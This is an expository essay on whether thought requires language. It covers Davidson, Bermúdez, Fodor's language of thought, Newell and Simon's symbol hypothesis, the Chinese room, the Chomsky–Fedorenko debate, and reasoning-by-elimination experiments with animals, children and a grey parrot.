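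Because of such admissions, some readers think Davidson never meant to deny that animals think. On this more charitable reading, he shows only that we could never confirm that they do. His writing gives this reading some support. Discussing monkeys that cry out at danger, he said we don't need to attribute beliefs to them to explain what they do, but added, "I am not arguing that they don't have intentions or beliefs".

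We can predict the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying that it wants to hit the plane, but engineers can explain its flight without mentioning wants. According to the sceptical reading, saying that Malcolm's dog believes the cat is in the oak may likewise be only a convenient way to describe a causal process, and nothing the dog does could show otherwise. Defenders of this reading say we can't replace talk of a person's beliefs in this way, because people act for reasons and recognise some of their own actions as mistakes.

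If this is all Davidson showed, he did not establish that language is constitutively necessary for thought. A dog might think without language even if we could never prove it. But if a creature has beliefs by virtue of being interpretable, as he held, the dog cannot have beliefs that no interpreter could discover. Davidson can say that the dog has no beliefs because nobody can interpret it, but then he still needs an argument that only speakers are interpretable. Otherwise, he must accept that beliefs can exist where interpretation fails.

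The doubt may also apply to people. Davidson himself described someone pulling on both ends of a string, who may want to break it or may be struggling against herself to see which side wins. Asking her helps, but her answer needs interpretation too, and people are not always right about themselves. Pompe-Alama imagines a neighbour who says he is saving for a holiday and the next day walks into the casino where he usually loses money. Most of us would trust his behaviour over his words. A sceptic who accepts such fallible evidence about the neighbour has to explain why it is never good enough for the dog.

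### Why speakers must have beliefs

The other half of Davidson's view, that language is sufficient for propositional attitudes, is much easier to defend. *Thought and talk* (1975) gives the example of someone who says "The candle is out". To be speaking English, she must intend to use words that are true only if the candle is out, and she must believe that the sounds she is making are such words. Someone without any such intentions or beliefs would not be speaking a language.

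Speech is therefore sufficient for thought because, in Davidson's sense, a creature speaks only if it has beliefs and intentions. A parrot that says "The candle is out" is not a counterexample, because it does not speak in this sense. A fluent person who cannot solve puzzles does not refute Davidson either, because his claim implies only that speakers have some beliefs, not that they reason well. But we cannot use speech as an independent test for beliefs, because we would have to know that a creature has beliefs and intentions before we could say that it speaks.

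Some speech may not involve such sophisticated thoughts. Gauker (2026) argues that basic linguistic communication can rely on thinking in images, and that we can explain it without a theory of meaning. If he is right, people might manage simple exchanges without any beliefs about when their words are true, and the candle example would apply only to more reflective speech.

### Thoughts unlike sentences

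Michael Dummett, who like Davidson tied thought closely to language, allowed that animals have what he called "proto-thoughts". These are spatial, come from perception and lack the conceptual structure of a sentence. Dummett thought people have them too. A canoeist who judges where an oncoming boat is heading, and how to avoid it, is concentrating hard but need not be using words. Dummett held that proto-thoughts cannot be separated from what the creature is doing or perceiving at the time. On this view, Malcolm's dog could have one while pawing at the oak, but could not wonder that evening whether the cat ever came down.

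Bar-On looks for a position between Davidson's and that of the philosopher Paul Grice, who put thought before language. For Grice, to mean something by a sound is to intend it to affect a listener by getting the listener to recognise that intention. This implies that our ancestors had elaborate thoughts about one another's minds before they had words. Davidson avoids this implication but doesn't explain the origin of thought. He accepted that a stage without thought is followed by a stage with it, and said that we lack a vocabulary for the steps in between.

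Bar-On thinks the way animals express their states of mind can supply these steps. A meerkat on guard gives an alarm call while staring at the predator, so the others learn that it is alarmed and what is alarming it. A cowering dog shows how afraid it is, which dog it fears and that it may slink away. Bar-On infers that animals have "brute thoughts", such as fear of another dog, which are directed at things in the world but do not divide into separate concepts that the animal could recombine.

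Bar-On proposes that the contents of such thoughts can't go beyond what the animal can communicate. This looks too restrictive, because a bird that hides food may remember where it is and be unable to tell anyone. Bar-On answers with Malcolm's distinction between thinking something and having the thought occur to one. Her limit applies only to thoughts that occur to the animal, so the processes that guide the bird back to its food can be of any complexity. But she leaves a full defence of the limit for another occasion, and it is unclear why a thought could occur to an animal only if the animal could express it.

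Other philosophers credit animals with much more than brute thoughts. According to Bar-On, Carruthers holds that even bees have propositional attitudes whose contents meet the demanding Generality Constraint. Under this constraint, a creature that can think that the nectar is to the north and that the hive is to the south must also be able to think that the nectar is to the south. The dispute with Davidson is then about whether animals can recombine the parts of their thoughts, rather than whether they think at all.

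### Bermúdez on thinking about thoughts

In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), Bermúdez accepts that animals and infants have beliefs, but he denies that they can evaluate them. Malcolm's dog can't ask whether it has good grounds for believing that the cat is in the oak. The dog's owner, who saw the cat swerve, can think that the dog's belief is reasonable but false. Bermúdez argues that she needs language to do so:

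1. To evaluate a thought, or to attribute it to someone as a belief, one must make the thought an object of one's own thinking.
2. One can do this only by means of something that expresses the thought, that one is conscious of, and whose structure shows how the thought is related to others, for example what follows from it.
3. The candidates are sentences of a public language, sentences of a mental language, and images, models or maps.
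4. Nobody is conscious of sentences in a mental language.
5. Images, models and maps do not have the right structure.
6. Therefore thinking about thoughts requires sentences of a public language, spoken or silent.

Bermúdez's view is compatible with chimpanzees keeping track of what their rivals can see. To know that a rival sees a banana, a chimpanzee has to relate the rival to the banana, not to a thought. Bermúdez denies that animals without language can think about others' beliefs. He also thinks that reasoning with "not" involves thinking about whether a thought is true, so he allows these animals only a simpler substitute for negation.

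It would be hard to tell whether an animal had crossed this line. In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, Bennett imagines an animal, Agent, that does something in order to make another animal, Patience, act in a certain way. Even if we are satisfied that Agent acts intentionally, we may not know whether it expects to succeed by changing what Patience thinks or has simply learned that one action leads to the other. Roskies reports Robert Lurz's suggestion that animals might attribute states with propositional contents because these help to predict behaviour, without thinking of them as true or false. If so, attributing something like a belief would not require the kind of evaluation that interests Bermúdez.

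Experiments on whether animals know when they are uncertain seem to bear more directly on his claim. In the 1990s J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a high tone and another for any lower tone. It could press a third paddle to skip the trial, and did so mostly when the tone was close to the boundary. In a 2001 study by Robert Hampton, rhesus monkeys could decline a memory test and take a less attractive reward instead. They did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not refuse. One explanation is that the animals opted out when they judged their own perceptions or memories to be unreliable.

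Carruthers argued in 2008 that such results can be explained without thoughts about thoughts. The dolphin may be weakly and equally inclined to treat a tone as high and as low, and this may lead it to prefer the safe option without thinking about its own state. Even if the dolphin notices its uncertainty, it need not be considering a thought and the reasons for or against it, so the experiments do not refute Bermúdez.

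A more direct test is whether animals weigh evidence. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees conflicting clues about where food was hidden. The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the new clue was weaker and change it when the new clue was stronger. The researchers concluded that the animals were evaluating the evidence, which is close to what Bermúdez says requires language. He could reply that a chimpanzee might compare how strongly each clue suggests food without considering its own belief. But this would narrow his claim, because he would be conceding that animals can respond sensibly to good and bad evidence without sentences.

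A defender of mental language will question why whatever expresses a thought must be conscious. If people have mental sentences, they might also have mental sentences about those sentences, and use them without noticing. Bermúdez can answer that people evaluate thoughts deliberately, so they must be aware of what they are evaluating. This answer is persuasive for someone checking a proof, but less so for someone who sees a friend open the wrong drawer and knows at once that he thinks the scissors are there. She has attributed a belief to him, and she may not have said anything to herself.

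English sentences also do not always show how thoughts are related. "Every dog chased a cat" can mean that the dogs all chased the same cat or that they chased different cats, and it implies that some cat was chased by every dog only on the first interpretation. Someone who says the sentence silently to herself must already know which thought she means. If she can know that without another sentence, it is unclear why she needed the first one to think it.

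A picture can represent the content of a belief. A cartoonist can show what Malcolm's dog believes by drawing the cat in the oak inside a thought bubble. But the same picture could also represent the belief that an animal is in a tree, or that the oak is taller than the cat, and different things follow from each. There is also no obvious way for a picture to show that the cat is *not* in the oak. These problems support Bermúdez's case against pictures. His case against maps is weaker, because people can add, remove and move a map's separate symbols according to rules, much as they can with words.

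## Reasoning with inner symbols, pictures and maps instead of words

Reasoning might need symbols even if it does not need words. One way to solve the equation 3x + 4 = x + 10 is to subtract x from both sides, subtract 4, and halve what remains, which gives x = 3. Each step depends only on the symbols and their arrangement, so a person who knows no English can do it, and so can a machine. Perhaps all reasoning works like this, with symbols in the head when there are none on paper. Or perhaps people sometimes reason with pictures or maps, or without anything that counts as a symbol.

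### Fodor's sentences in the head

Fodor thought that reasoning consists of operations on sentences in a mental language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes someone who believes that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale. On Fodor's theory, she has a mental sentence for each belief, and together they cause a third sentence with the meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal. The mental word for whales means the same in both premises, so a rule can apply to them by their form alone, producing "a is a G" from any sentences of the form "Fs are Gs" and "a is an F". A machine could follow this rule without knowing what a whale is, and it would never get from true premises to a false conclusion. Fodor took this to explain how a physical thing such as a brain can be rational.

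Daniel Dennett objected that a belief need not correspond to any symbol. He had heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's moves, but no symbol in the program meant this. Fodor answered that the program does have symbols for the positions of the pieces, and its tendency to move the queen early comes from how it processes them. He required a mental sentence only for thoughts that are actual steps in someone's thinking. Most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter, but they need no mental sentence about it until the question comes up.

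One argument for a mental language is that thought is productive, meaning that a person could have an unlimited number of different thoughts. She can think about John's daughter, his daughter's daughter, and so on. A finite brain could not store all these thoughts separately, but it could build them from a small stock of symbols by applying the same rule repeatedly. Critics reply that nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts, so the unlimited ability that the argument tries to explain may not exist.

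The argument from systematicity avoids this problem:

1. Whoever can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. Therefore thoughts have parts that a thinker can rearrange, as sentences do.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that inference is systematic too. Anyone who can infer that it is raining from "it is raining and it is cold" can infer that the shop is shut from "the shop is shut and the lights are off". A single rule that allows dropping either half of an "and" sentence would explain both abilities.

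The first premise is less clearly true of animals. Baboons keep track of who outranks whom in their troop, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that some researchers take this as evidence of combinable mental symbols, though the evidence is controversial. A baboon that knows one female outranks another can presumably also represent the reverse, since ranks change, but we can't confirm this by asking the baboon.

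There is a different reason to doubt the second premise. *Explainability Through Systematicity* distinguishes the systematicity of thinking, which concerns what thoughts a person can have, from the systematicity of what she thinks, which concerns how the contents of thoughts are related. The contents "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" are related no matter who thinks them, but it does not follow that the corresponding brain states share parts. Fodor agreed, and relied instead on the fact that people who can have one thought can have the other, which he regarded as a fact about human minds that could have been otherwise. Terence Horgan and John Tienson try to explain this fact by pointing out that we survive by keeping track of objects and their changing properties. That may explain why our minds are systematic, but it does not explain how they do it, which is what the mental language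 is meant to explain.

### The thought behind a first word

Fodor also argued that nobody could learn a first word without being able to think already:

1. To learn what "cat" means, a child must guess that it applies to cats and then test the guess.
2. To make this guess, she must already be able to think about cats.
3. Therefore she can think about cats before she knows any word for them.

This seems to lead to a regress. If the child makes her guess in a mental language, she must have a mental word for cats, and if she learned that word by guessing too, she needed another language to guess in. Fodor answered that nobody learns the mental language, because it is innate. Critics found this preposterous, since it seems to imply that babies are born with the concept of a carburettor. But by "innate" Fodor meant only "unlearned". He accepted that people acquire the concept through experience,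 though in a way more like catching a cold than confirming a hypothesis.

The most common objection is that guessing and testing is not the only way to learn. A child who often hears "cat" when a cat is in the room might gradually come to use the word for the right animals without ever forming a hypothesis about it. Nicholas Shea argues that artificial neural networks can acquire concepts in a similar way and that this is genuine learning.

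Even if Fodor's argument succeeds, it does not show that the child thinks in mental sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument applies to any theory on which people have concepts. Before she learns the word "cat", the child might think of cats using an image. The argument is therefore stronger as an objection to the view that all thought depends on public language than as support for a mental language.

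If understanding an English word means translating it into a mental word, it seems that one must then understand the mental word too, which threatens a similar regress. Fodor's defenders reply that mental sentences are just the states in which thinking takes place, and that nobody hears, reads or interprets them. On this view, a person "understands" them only in the sense that her thoughts follow one another in ways that fit their meanings.

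### The revival of the mental language since 2022

In his early work, Fodor argued that there had to be a mental language. In "The Best Game in Town", published online in 2022, Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argue instead that a mental language explains a wide range of experimental results better than rival theories do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they list six properties that tend to occur together in a mental language, so finding one makes it more likely that the others are present.

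| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Separate parts | One can delete "red" from "a red dog", but one can't remove the red from a picture of the dog and leave the dog's shape |
| Parts that stay the same in different roles | The same symbol stands for Mary whether she loves or is loved |
| Predicates that apply to things | Applying "fly" to pigs gives "pigs fly", which is false |
| Logical operators | "Not", "or" and "if" |
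| Automatic inference | Someone who notices that the milk is finished thinks at once that she should buy some |
| Abstract content | Justice, which does not look like anything |

Some of the evidence comes from how people judge conclusions. People tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, but an argument's logic also affects how they judge whether its conclusion is true. Consider the argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly." When people have only to say whether the conclusion of such an argument is true, they are on average slower to reject it if it follows from the premises. This happens even when they have a distracting second task, and even when the experimenters tell them to consider only whether the conclusion is believable. It seems that people can't help noticing what follows from what, as one would expect if quick, automatic thinking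 used mental sentences with logical form. But the participants read the premises in a public language, and they might have imagined the situation instead of applying a rule to sentences. Tests on infants and animals avoid the first problem.

Sam McGrath and colleagues ask in the title of a 2023 commentary whether the six properties are "the footprints or the bear itself", that is, evidence of a mental language or the language itself. The properties are good evidence only if nothing else produces similar ones, and a neural network might treat Mary the same way in both roles without containing a symbol for her. It is also hard to say what would refute the hypothesis, because Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors allow that a mental language may lack some of the six properties and that other formats may have a few of them. So it is sometimes unclear whether a format is a language.

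### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Fodor's theory is about minds like ours, but *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) makes a claim about anything that acts intelligently. The paper defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns called symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if it enables the system to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might have a symbol that designates its charging station, because the symbol enables the robot to find its way back. The system must also be able to carry out processes that its expressions designate, as a computer does when it runs a program, and to hold a practically unlimited number of expressions.

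Their hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By general intelligent action they mean behaviour that suits the system's ends and circumstances in any real situation, with about the same scope as human action. They define the two crucial words as follows:

- "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.
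- "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised further so that it shows general intelligence.

Newell and Simon use "necessary" in its ordinary sense, but by "sufficient" they mean that a physical symbol system has the means for intelligence, not that it is guaranteed to be intelligent. A computer with no programs on it is a physical symbol system but does nothing intelligent, just as a big enough pile of bricks is sufficient for a house, although somebody still has to build it. To refute this claim, one would have to show that no program could produce intelligence.

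As evidence that manipulating symbols is sufficient for general intelligence, Newell and Simon cited two decades of programs that solved puzzles, understood some English and played chess well enough to compete with serious amateurs. Their evidence that it is necessary came from psychology. They had asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and used the transcripts to design a program called the General Problem Solver, which worked in similar steps. This method probably favours symbols, because people can report aloud only the thinking they can put into words.

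Newell and Simon also pointed out that no rival theory was as specific as theirs. They compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which is important even though many diseases are not caused by germs. But their definition of "necessary" is stricter than this comparison suggests, because it allows no exceptions.

### Networks that seem to have no symbols

In the 1980s connectionism became a serious rival to the symbolic approach. A connectionist network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit's activity depends on how active its neighbours are and how strongly they are connected to it, and the network learns by changing these strengths. It contains no list of rules, and nobody has written symbols into it. If such a network can reason, it looks like an exception to Newell and Simon's claim.

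Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if a network contains symbols with parts, connectionism is merely an account of how the brain builds a symbol system. If it doesn't, they argued, connectionism cannot explain why thought is systematic. They accepted that one can build a network that represents both that Mary loves John and that John loves Mary. But one can just as well build a network that represents only the first, so connectionism does not explain why human minds can always represent both.

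Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers and others answered that a network can represent structure without having separate symbols as parts. In a toy example, 3 stands for Mary, 5 stands for John, and a network has two units. The first unit's activity is the lover's number plus the loved one's, and the second unit's activity is the lover's number minus the loved one's.

| Thought | First unit | Second unit |
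|---|---|---|
| Mary loves John | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| John loves Mary | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Neither unit stands for Mary or John, but half the sum of their activities always gives the lover, and half the difference gives the loved one. For the first thought, the lover is (8 − 2) / 2 = 3, which is Mary, and the loved one is (8 − (−2)) / 2 = 5, which is John. Real models use long lists of numbers, but the principle is similar. Further units could use this information to draw conclusions about who loves whom.

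Fodor denied that this is the right sort of structure, because he held that a complex symbol is present only if its parts are, and the network contains no 3 or 5. The philosopher Murat Aydede disagrees and thinks such a network might still have a mental language. So whether networks are a counterexample depends partly on what it takes for a thought to have parts. Newell and Simon's claim has the same difficulty, because if we call a network a symbol system whenever we can extract structured information from it, it is hard to imagine an intelligent system that would count against it.

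People usually run networks on ordinary digital computers, which are physical symbol systems. A computer running an intelligent network is therefore a symbol system organised to act intelligently, which supports Newell and Simon's claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. It gives little support to their claim that symbol systems are necessary, because the computer's symbols designate the strengths of connections, not Mary or John, and the same network could in principle run on hardware that uses no such symbols. Newell and Simon insisted that they were saying more than that a computer can carry out any computation we can specify. The issue has become more pressing with present-day language models, which are very large networks.

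### One inference in sentences and in a diagram

Suppose that the spoon is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the knife. It follows that the spoon is to the left of the knife. To derive this from sentences, one needs a further premise or rule:

1. The spoon is to the left of the plate.
2. The plate is to the left of the knife.
3. If one thing is to the left of a second, and the second is to the left of a third, then the first is to the left of the third.
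4. Therefore the spoon is to the left of the knife.

With a diagram, one draws the objects in the order that the premises give:

```
spoon     plate     knife
```

The reasoner can then read the conclusion off the diagram. Line 3 is unnecessary because marks on paper already satisfy it. However, the diagram also contains details that the premises do not support, such as equal gaps between the objects, and the reasoner has to know to ignore them.

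The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argues that people mostly reason in the second way. They imagine a situation in which the premises are true, which he calls a mental model, and see what else is true in it. If the premises allow several situations, they have to check them all. In 1989 Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird tested this with problems like the following:

- **One arrangement.** The knife is to the right of the plate. The spoon is to the left of the plate. The cup is in front of the spoon. The jug is in front of the plate.
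- **Two arrangements.** The plate is to the right of the knife. The spoon is to the left of the plate. The cup is in front of the spoon. The jug is in front of the plate.

In both problems, people have to work out that the cup is to the left of the jug. The last three sentences are the same in each problem and are enough to prove this, so the problems should be equally hard if people reason by applying rules to sentences. But the second problem leaves open whether the knife is to the left or right of the spoon, so someone using mental models has to imagine two arrangements. People gave more correct answers to problems with only one arrangement. A defender of rules can reply that people don't know in advance that the first sentence is irrelevant, and may waste more effort on it in the second problem.

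Logical words such as "not" and "or" are harder to express in diagrams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is "this map or that one". A drawing of a park without a rabbit also leaves out foxes and kites, so it doesn't specifically show that there is no rabbit. Johnson-Laird represents "or" with a separate model for each possibility and "not" with a special symbol, so his models are not purely pictures. Some philosophers suppose that a dog at a crossroads chooses a path by comparing maps, which lets them explain its choice without "or" or "not".

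Models and maps are evidence against the view that all reasoning uses mental sentences, but not against Newell and Simon's view, because a model with separate tokens for the spoon and the plate is, in their sense, an expression made of symbols. Mental images are a better counterexample to their view. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether the two figures had the same shape. The further one figure was turned relative to the other, the longer people took to answer, as if they were turning an image in their heads at a steady speed. The gradual turning explains the timing, even if the image consists of many small symbols, like the pixels on a screen.

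Many researchers conclude that the mind uses several formats, and Fodor allowed for images alongside mental sentences. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson held a similar view in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis: Status and Prospects*, a 2007 review defending Newell and Simon. He granted that some intelligent systems need non-symbolic processes, particularly for perception, but thought these supplement symbols rather than replace them. He knew of no system that reasoned, understood language or made complex plans and was best described as using no symbols. That was a reasonable challenge in 2007, but neural networks now do all three, so it matters much more whether they contain symbols.

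### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", is the best-known argument that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He finds the matching shapes in the rulebook and passes back the characters it prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would have nothing the man lacks, so running a program cannot be sufficient for understanding.

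Newell and Simon can accept this conclusion because their hypothesis is about intelligent *action*, for which they require only appropriate behaviour, and the room answers questions as well as a Chinese speaker does. Searle's argument is a greater problem for anyone who says that manipulating symbols is sufficient for reasoning. If the man receives characters that mean "it is raining and it is cold" and passes out those for "it is raining", he has followed a reliable rule without knowing that the first statement supports the second. Someone who thinks the room reasons must say that following the rule is enough, or that something other than the man understands the connection.

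According to the "systems reply", the whole system of man, rulebook and boxes understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. But if his head then contained two systems that shared almost no information, his denial in English that he understands would be weak evidence, since the other system would say in Chinese that it does.

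The "robot reply" concedes that the man's symbols mean nothing to him, and proposes to give them meaning by putting the program in a robot that can see and handle things. Searle objected that the man would merely receive more characters, some of which happened to come from a camera. Fodor thought Searle had dismissed the reply too quickly. He agreed that manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning, but held that the right causal connections between symbols and things might be. Nilsson gave a similar answer to critics who say that computers shuffle meaningless symbols. He replied that Newell and Simon's definition of designation had required a connection to the world from the start. How much their definition requires is debatable. In a note to a reprint of their lecture, an editor says that it concerns only relationships within a computer, though Newell and Simon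 do say that a symbol system exists in a wider world of objects.

Others suggest that the program could simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that the man could do this too, by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, and would still understand nothing. If he is right, the problem also affects connectionist networks, because the pipes are a kind of connectionist network. Someone who prefers networks to symbol systems therefore cannot use Searle's argument against symbol systems without also casting doubt on networks.

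### Chomsky on what language is for

Chomsky's view that language is chiefly an instrument of thought is quite different from the similar-sounding view that we think in English. *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide* explains that linguists in Chomsky's tradition study an internal system that builds structured expressions, while most psychologists study language as a means of communication. The system's basic operation, Merge, joins two items into one, so "which" and "cat" become "which cat". It can then join the result to something else. Systems of thought use the resulting structures, and other systems turn some of them into speech or sign.

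Asoulin, in *Language as an instrument of thought* (2016), accepts that animals think in many ways without the internal system. He argues that the system makes a further kind of thought possible, one that is productive and systematic, and he sees little evidence of it in animals. He cites a thought experiment by the linguist Tanya Reinhart, who imagined a primate with all our concepts, our logic and our ability to perceive and produce speech sounds, but without the language faculty. Reinhart claimed that its logic would be almost useless to it, because logic applies to whole propositions, such as "the leopard is asleep", and the primate would have only the concepts, with no way to combine them.

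The primate is helpless only if the language faculty alone can combine concepts. Fodor thought that the mental language combines them and that English merely expresses the result. He and Chomsky can agree that human thought needs a mechanism for combining concepts but disagree about whether that mechanism belongs to language. People with severe aphasia are relevant because they may have lost the ability to combine words but not thoughts.

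Chomsky has long argued that ambiguity is evidence that language is not primarily for communication. "John said Bill left yesterday" can mean that Bill left yesterday or that John said so yesterday. If language were designed for communication, Chomsky argues, it would not contain so many sentences that can mislead a listener. Asoulin adds that listeners tend to attach "yesterday" to the nearer verb, "left", because they generally prefer the closest attachment. He thinks the language system itself works efficiently and causes trouble only when people use it to communicate.

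Fedorenko and colleagues reverse the argument by saying that ambiguity makes communication more efficient, because speakers can leave out what the listener already knows and use the same short words for several purposes. A language without ambiguity would need far more words and much longer sentences. Somebody constructed one, but it was too complicated for people to learn. They also argue that we would not expect ambiguity if language were for thinking, since our thoughts do not seem ambiguous. For example, the speaker knows whether she means that Bill left yesterday.

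The first part of this reply answers Chomsky well, because ambiguity is no evidence against the view that language is for communication if it lets people communicate with less effort. The second part is weaker. For Chomsky, the two meanings have different internal structures, which become indistinguishable only when somebody says the words aloud. The internal system could therefore be free of this ambiguity even though English is full of it.

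In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* (2024), the linguist Jeffrey Watumull quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that "Thoughts themselves are ambiguous", which Minsky gave as the reason we often find it hard to put them into words. But being unsure what you think is different from knowing exactly what you mean and saying it in an ambiguous sentence. Watumull also does not answer the point that ambiguity saves effort.

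Watumull's main argument is about sentences such as "Which cat did Alice see?" The listener has to work out that "which cat" is the object of "see", although they are at opposite ends of the sentence. It would be easier to follow if speakers said the phrase in both places, as in "Which cat did Alice see which cat?" They say it only once, and Watumull concludes that language sacrifices ease of communication to save computation. However, saying it once also saves the speaker effort, and Fedorenko's team count ease of production as part of efficient communication. Both theories therefore predict that speakers will say the phrase only once.

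Word order gives each side some support. In "Lana ate five apples", the words "five" and "apples" belong together and are next to each other. Fedorenko and colleagues cite a study of 37 languages in which related words were closer together than they would be in a random order, which makes sentences easier to say and understand. But in "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", "instinctively" goes with "swim", although "fly" is nearer. Asoulin takes such cases to show that the rules of grammar follow internal structure even when going by distance would be easier for listeners. Fedorenko's team can reply that this structure also helps communication, because it lets people express many meanings with rules simple enough to learn.

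Language may not have a single function. Asoulin compares it to the heart, whose function is to pump blood if we want to explain circulation, but whose sounds also give doctors information. *Why language really is not a communication system* suggests that language evolved for some other purpose and that people only later used it to communicate, and Fedorenko's team agree that a trait's function can change. So even if language evolved for communication, some reasoning could now depend on it, just as typing depends on fingers that did not evolve for typing.

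Watumull goes further than Asoulin and identifies thought with language. He denies that brain scans or cases of aphasia could refute this view, because they test how people use their knowledge of language, not whether they have it. He compares people with aphasia to people who know a language but cannot read. The comparison is fair for a patient who understands sentences but cannot speak, but less convincing for someone like G.S., who has trouble with grammar both in the sentences he hears and in those he produces. The claim that G.S. still reasons by means of an intact knowledge of language would need evidence of that knowledge other than his reasoning.

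## Reasoning by elimination in animals and infants

In an ancient story, a dog chasing a hare reaches a three-way fork in the path. It sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Chrysippus, a Greek logician of the third century BC, supposedly said the dog reasons that the hare took one of the three paths, but not the first or second, so it took the third. According to Andrew Aberdein, scholars at Cambridge were still arguing about the dog in 1615, when they debated before King James whether dogs use logic. John Preston of Queens' College said that a hound knows the hare went this way or that way, "smells out the minor with his nose" (the second premise), and follows the conclusion.

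Reasoning by elimination, which logicians call the disjunctive syllogism, has the form "A or B; not A; so B". It is a convenient test of reasoning without words because experimenters can set it up with hidden food. It also seems to require the concepts "or" and "not", which are hard to express in pictures or maps.

Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues (2018), in *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?*, describe a 2001 experiment that tested whether dogs reason by elimination. Dogs and five-year-old children watched a man carry a toy behind three barriers in turn and come out with empty hands. Anyone reasoning by elimination should speed up after finding nothing behind two barriers, because the toy must be behind the third. The children sped up, but the dogs slowed down, as if they were losing interest. The dogs may still have worked out where the toy was, but nothing in their behaviour suggests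 that they did.

### Two cups

Most later experiments use cups. In the version that the psychologist Josep Call tried on great apes in 2004, the experimenter hides food under one of two cups behind a screen, removes the screen, and shows the ape that one cup is empty by lifting it. The ape then chooses a cup. Some chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans chose the other cup, as some parrots, crows, lemurs and dogs have since. Children can do this from about 17 months.

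An ape could pass this test without reasoning, just by avoiding a cup it has seen to be empty. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) describes how Call tested this explanation. He hid food under one of two cups behind a barrier, while a third cup stood untouched in full view. Then he showed the ape what was under one of the two cups, took that cup away, and let the ape choose between the other cup of the pair and the untouched one. When he had taken away the empty cup, the apes preferred the other cup of the pair. An ape that only avoids empty cups would have had no preference, because the empty cup was gone. When he had taken away the cup with the food, the apes had no preference, as if they knew no food was left.

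In 2016, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out a remaining weakness in the two-cup test. An animal might think "maybe it's under A, maybe it's under B", cross off A when it turns out to be empty, and try B because it is the only place left, without becoming any more confident about B. Someone who reasons from "A or B" and "not A" becomes certain of B, but with only two cups both would choose B, so the test can't show which way an animal is reasoning.

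### Four cups

Mody and Carey therefore added a second pair of cups. The experimenter hides one sticker in A or B and another in C or D, then shows the child that one cup, say A, is empty. B must then contain a sticker, while C and D each have a one-in-two chance of containing one. A child who reasons by elimination should choose B. A child who has only crossed off A should choose B, C and D equally often, a third of the time each.

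They also used an easier version with three cups, hiding one sticker in a cup on its own and another in one of a pair. The child has nothing to eliminate and only needs to prefer a certain prize to a possible one. Brian Leahy, who ran this task with two dozen three-year-olds, told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that "the smart thing to do is to choose the singleton". But according to Pepperberg and colleagues, two-and-a-half-year-olds in Mody and Carey's study chose the single cup 47 per cent of the time, and even five-year-olds chose it only 72 per cent of the time.

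With four cups, the two-and-a-half-year-olds chose the certain cup 36 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The three-year-olds chose it 58 per cent of the time and the five-year-olds 76 per cent. Mody found the same improvement with age in a task without hidden objects. Children saw that blocks A and B together set off a machine, that C and D together did too, and that A alone did not. When asked to make the machine go, two-and-a-half-year-olds chose B, C and D equally often, although only B was sure to work.

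Children start to say "or" at about three, which is also when they start to pass. Learning the word might give them the concept, or make the concept easier to use. But younger children might also fail because they can't keep track of so many hidden things.

Leahy and Carey have a more radical explanation. They suggest that young children and animals have no concept of possibility. When something is uncertain, they imagine one way it could be and treat that as a fact. In the four-cup task, a child might imagine one sticker in A and the other in C. When she sees that A is empty, she moves the first imagined sticker to B. She now assumes that B and C both contain stickers and picks between them at random, so she chooses B, the certain cup, half the time. With three cups, she also has one real certainty and one imagined one, so she again chooses correctly half the time. Leahy and Carey think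 that learning words for possibility is a necessary stage in developing beyond this. Animals that pass these tests are evidence against the general form of that claim.

### Griffin and other parrots

Griffin, a grey parrot in Irene Pepperberg's laboratory, could name objects, colours and shapes in English but knew no words for "or", "not" or "if". His memory for hidden objects was about as good as an adult human's. He should therefore fail the four-cup task if children fail it because they lack the word "or", but he might pass if they fail because of poor memory.

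Griffin passed. Over three rounds with four cups, he chose the certain cup in 43 of 48 trials. With three cups, he did so in 33 of 40 trials, and in all 20 trials when the researchers repeated the task two and a half years later. No age group of children that Mody and Carey tested did as well.

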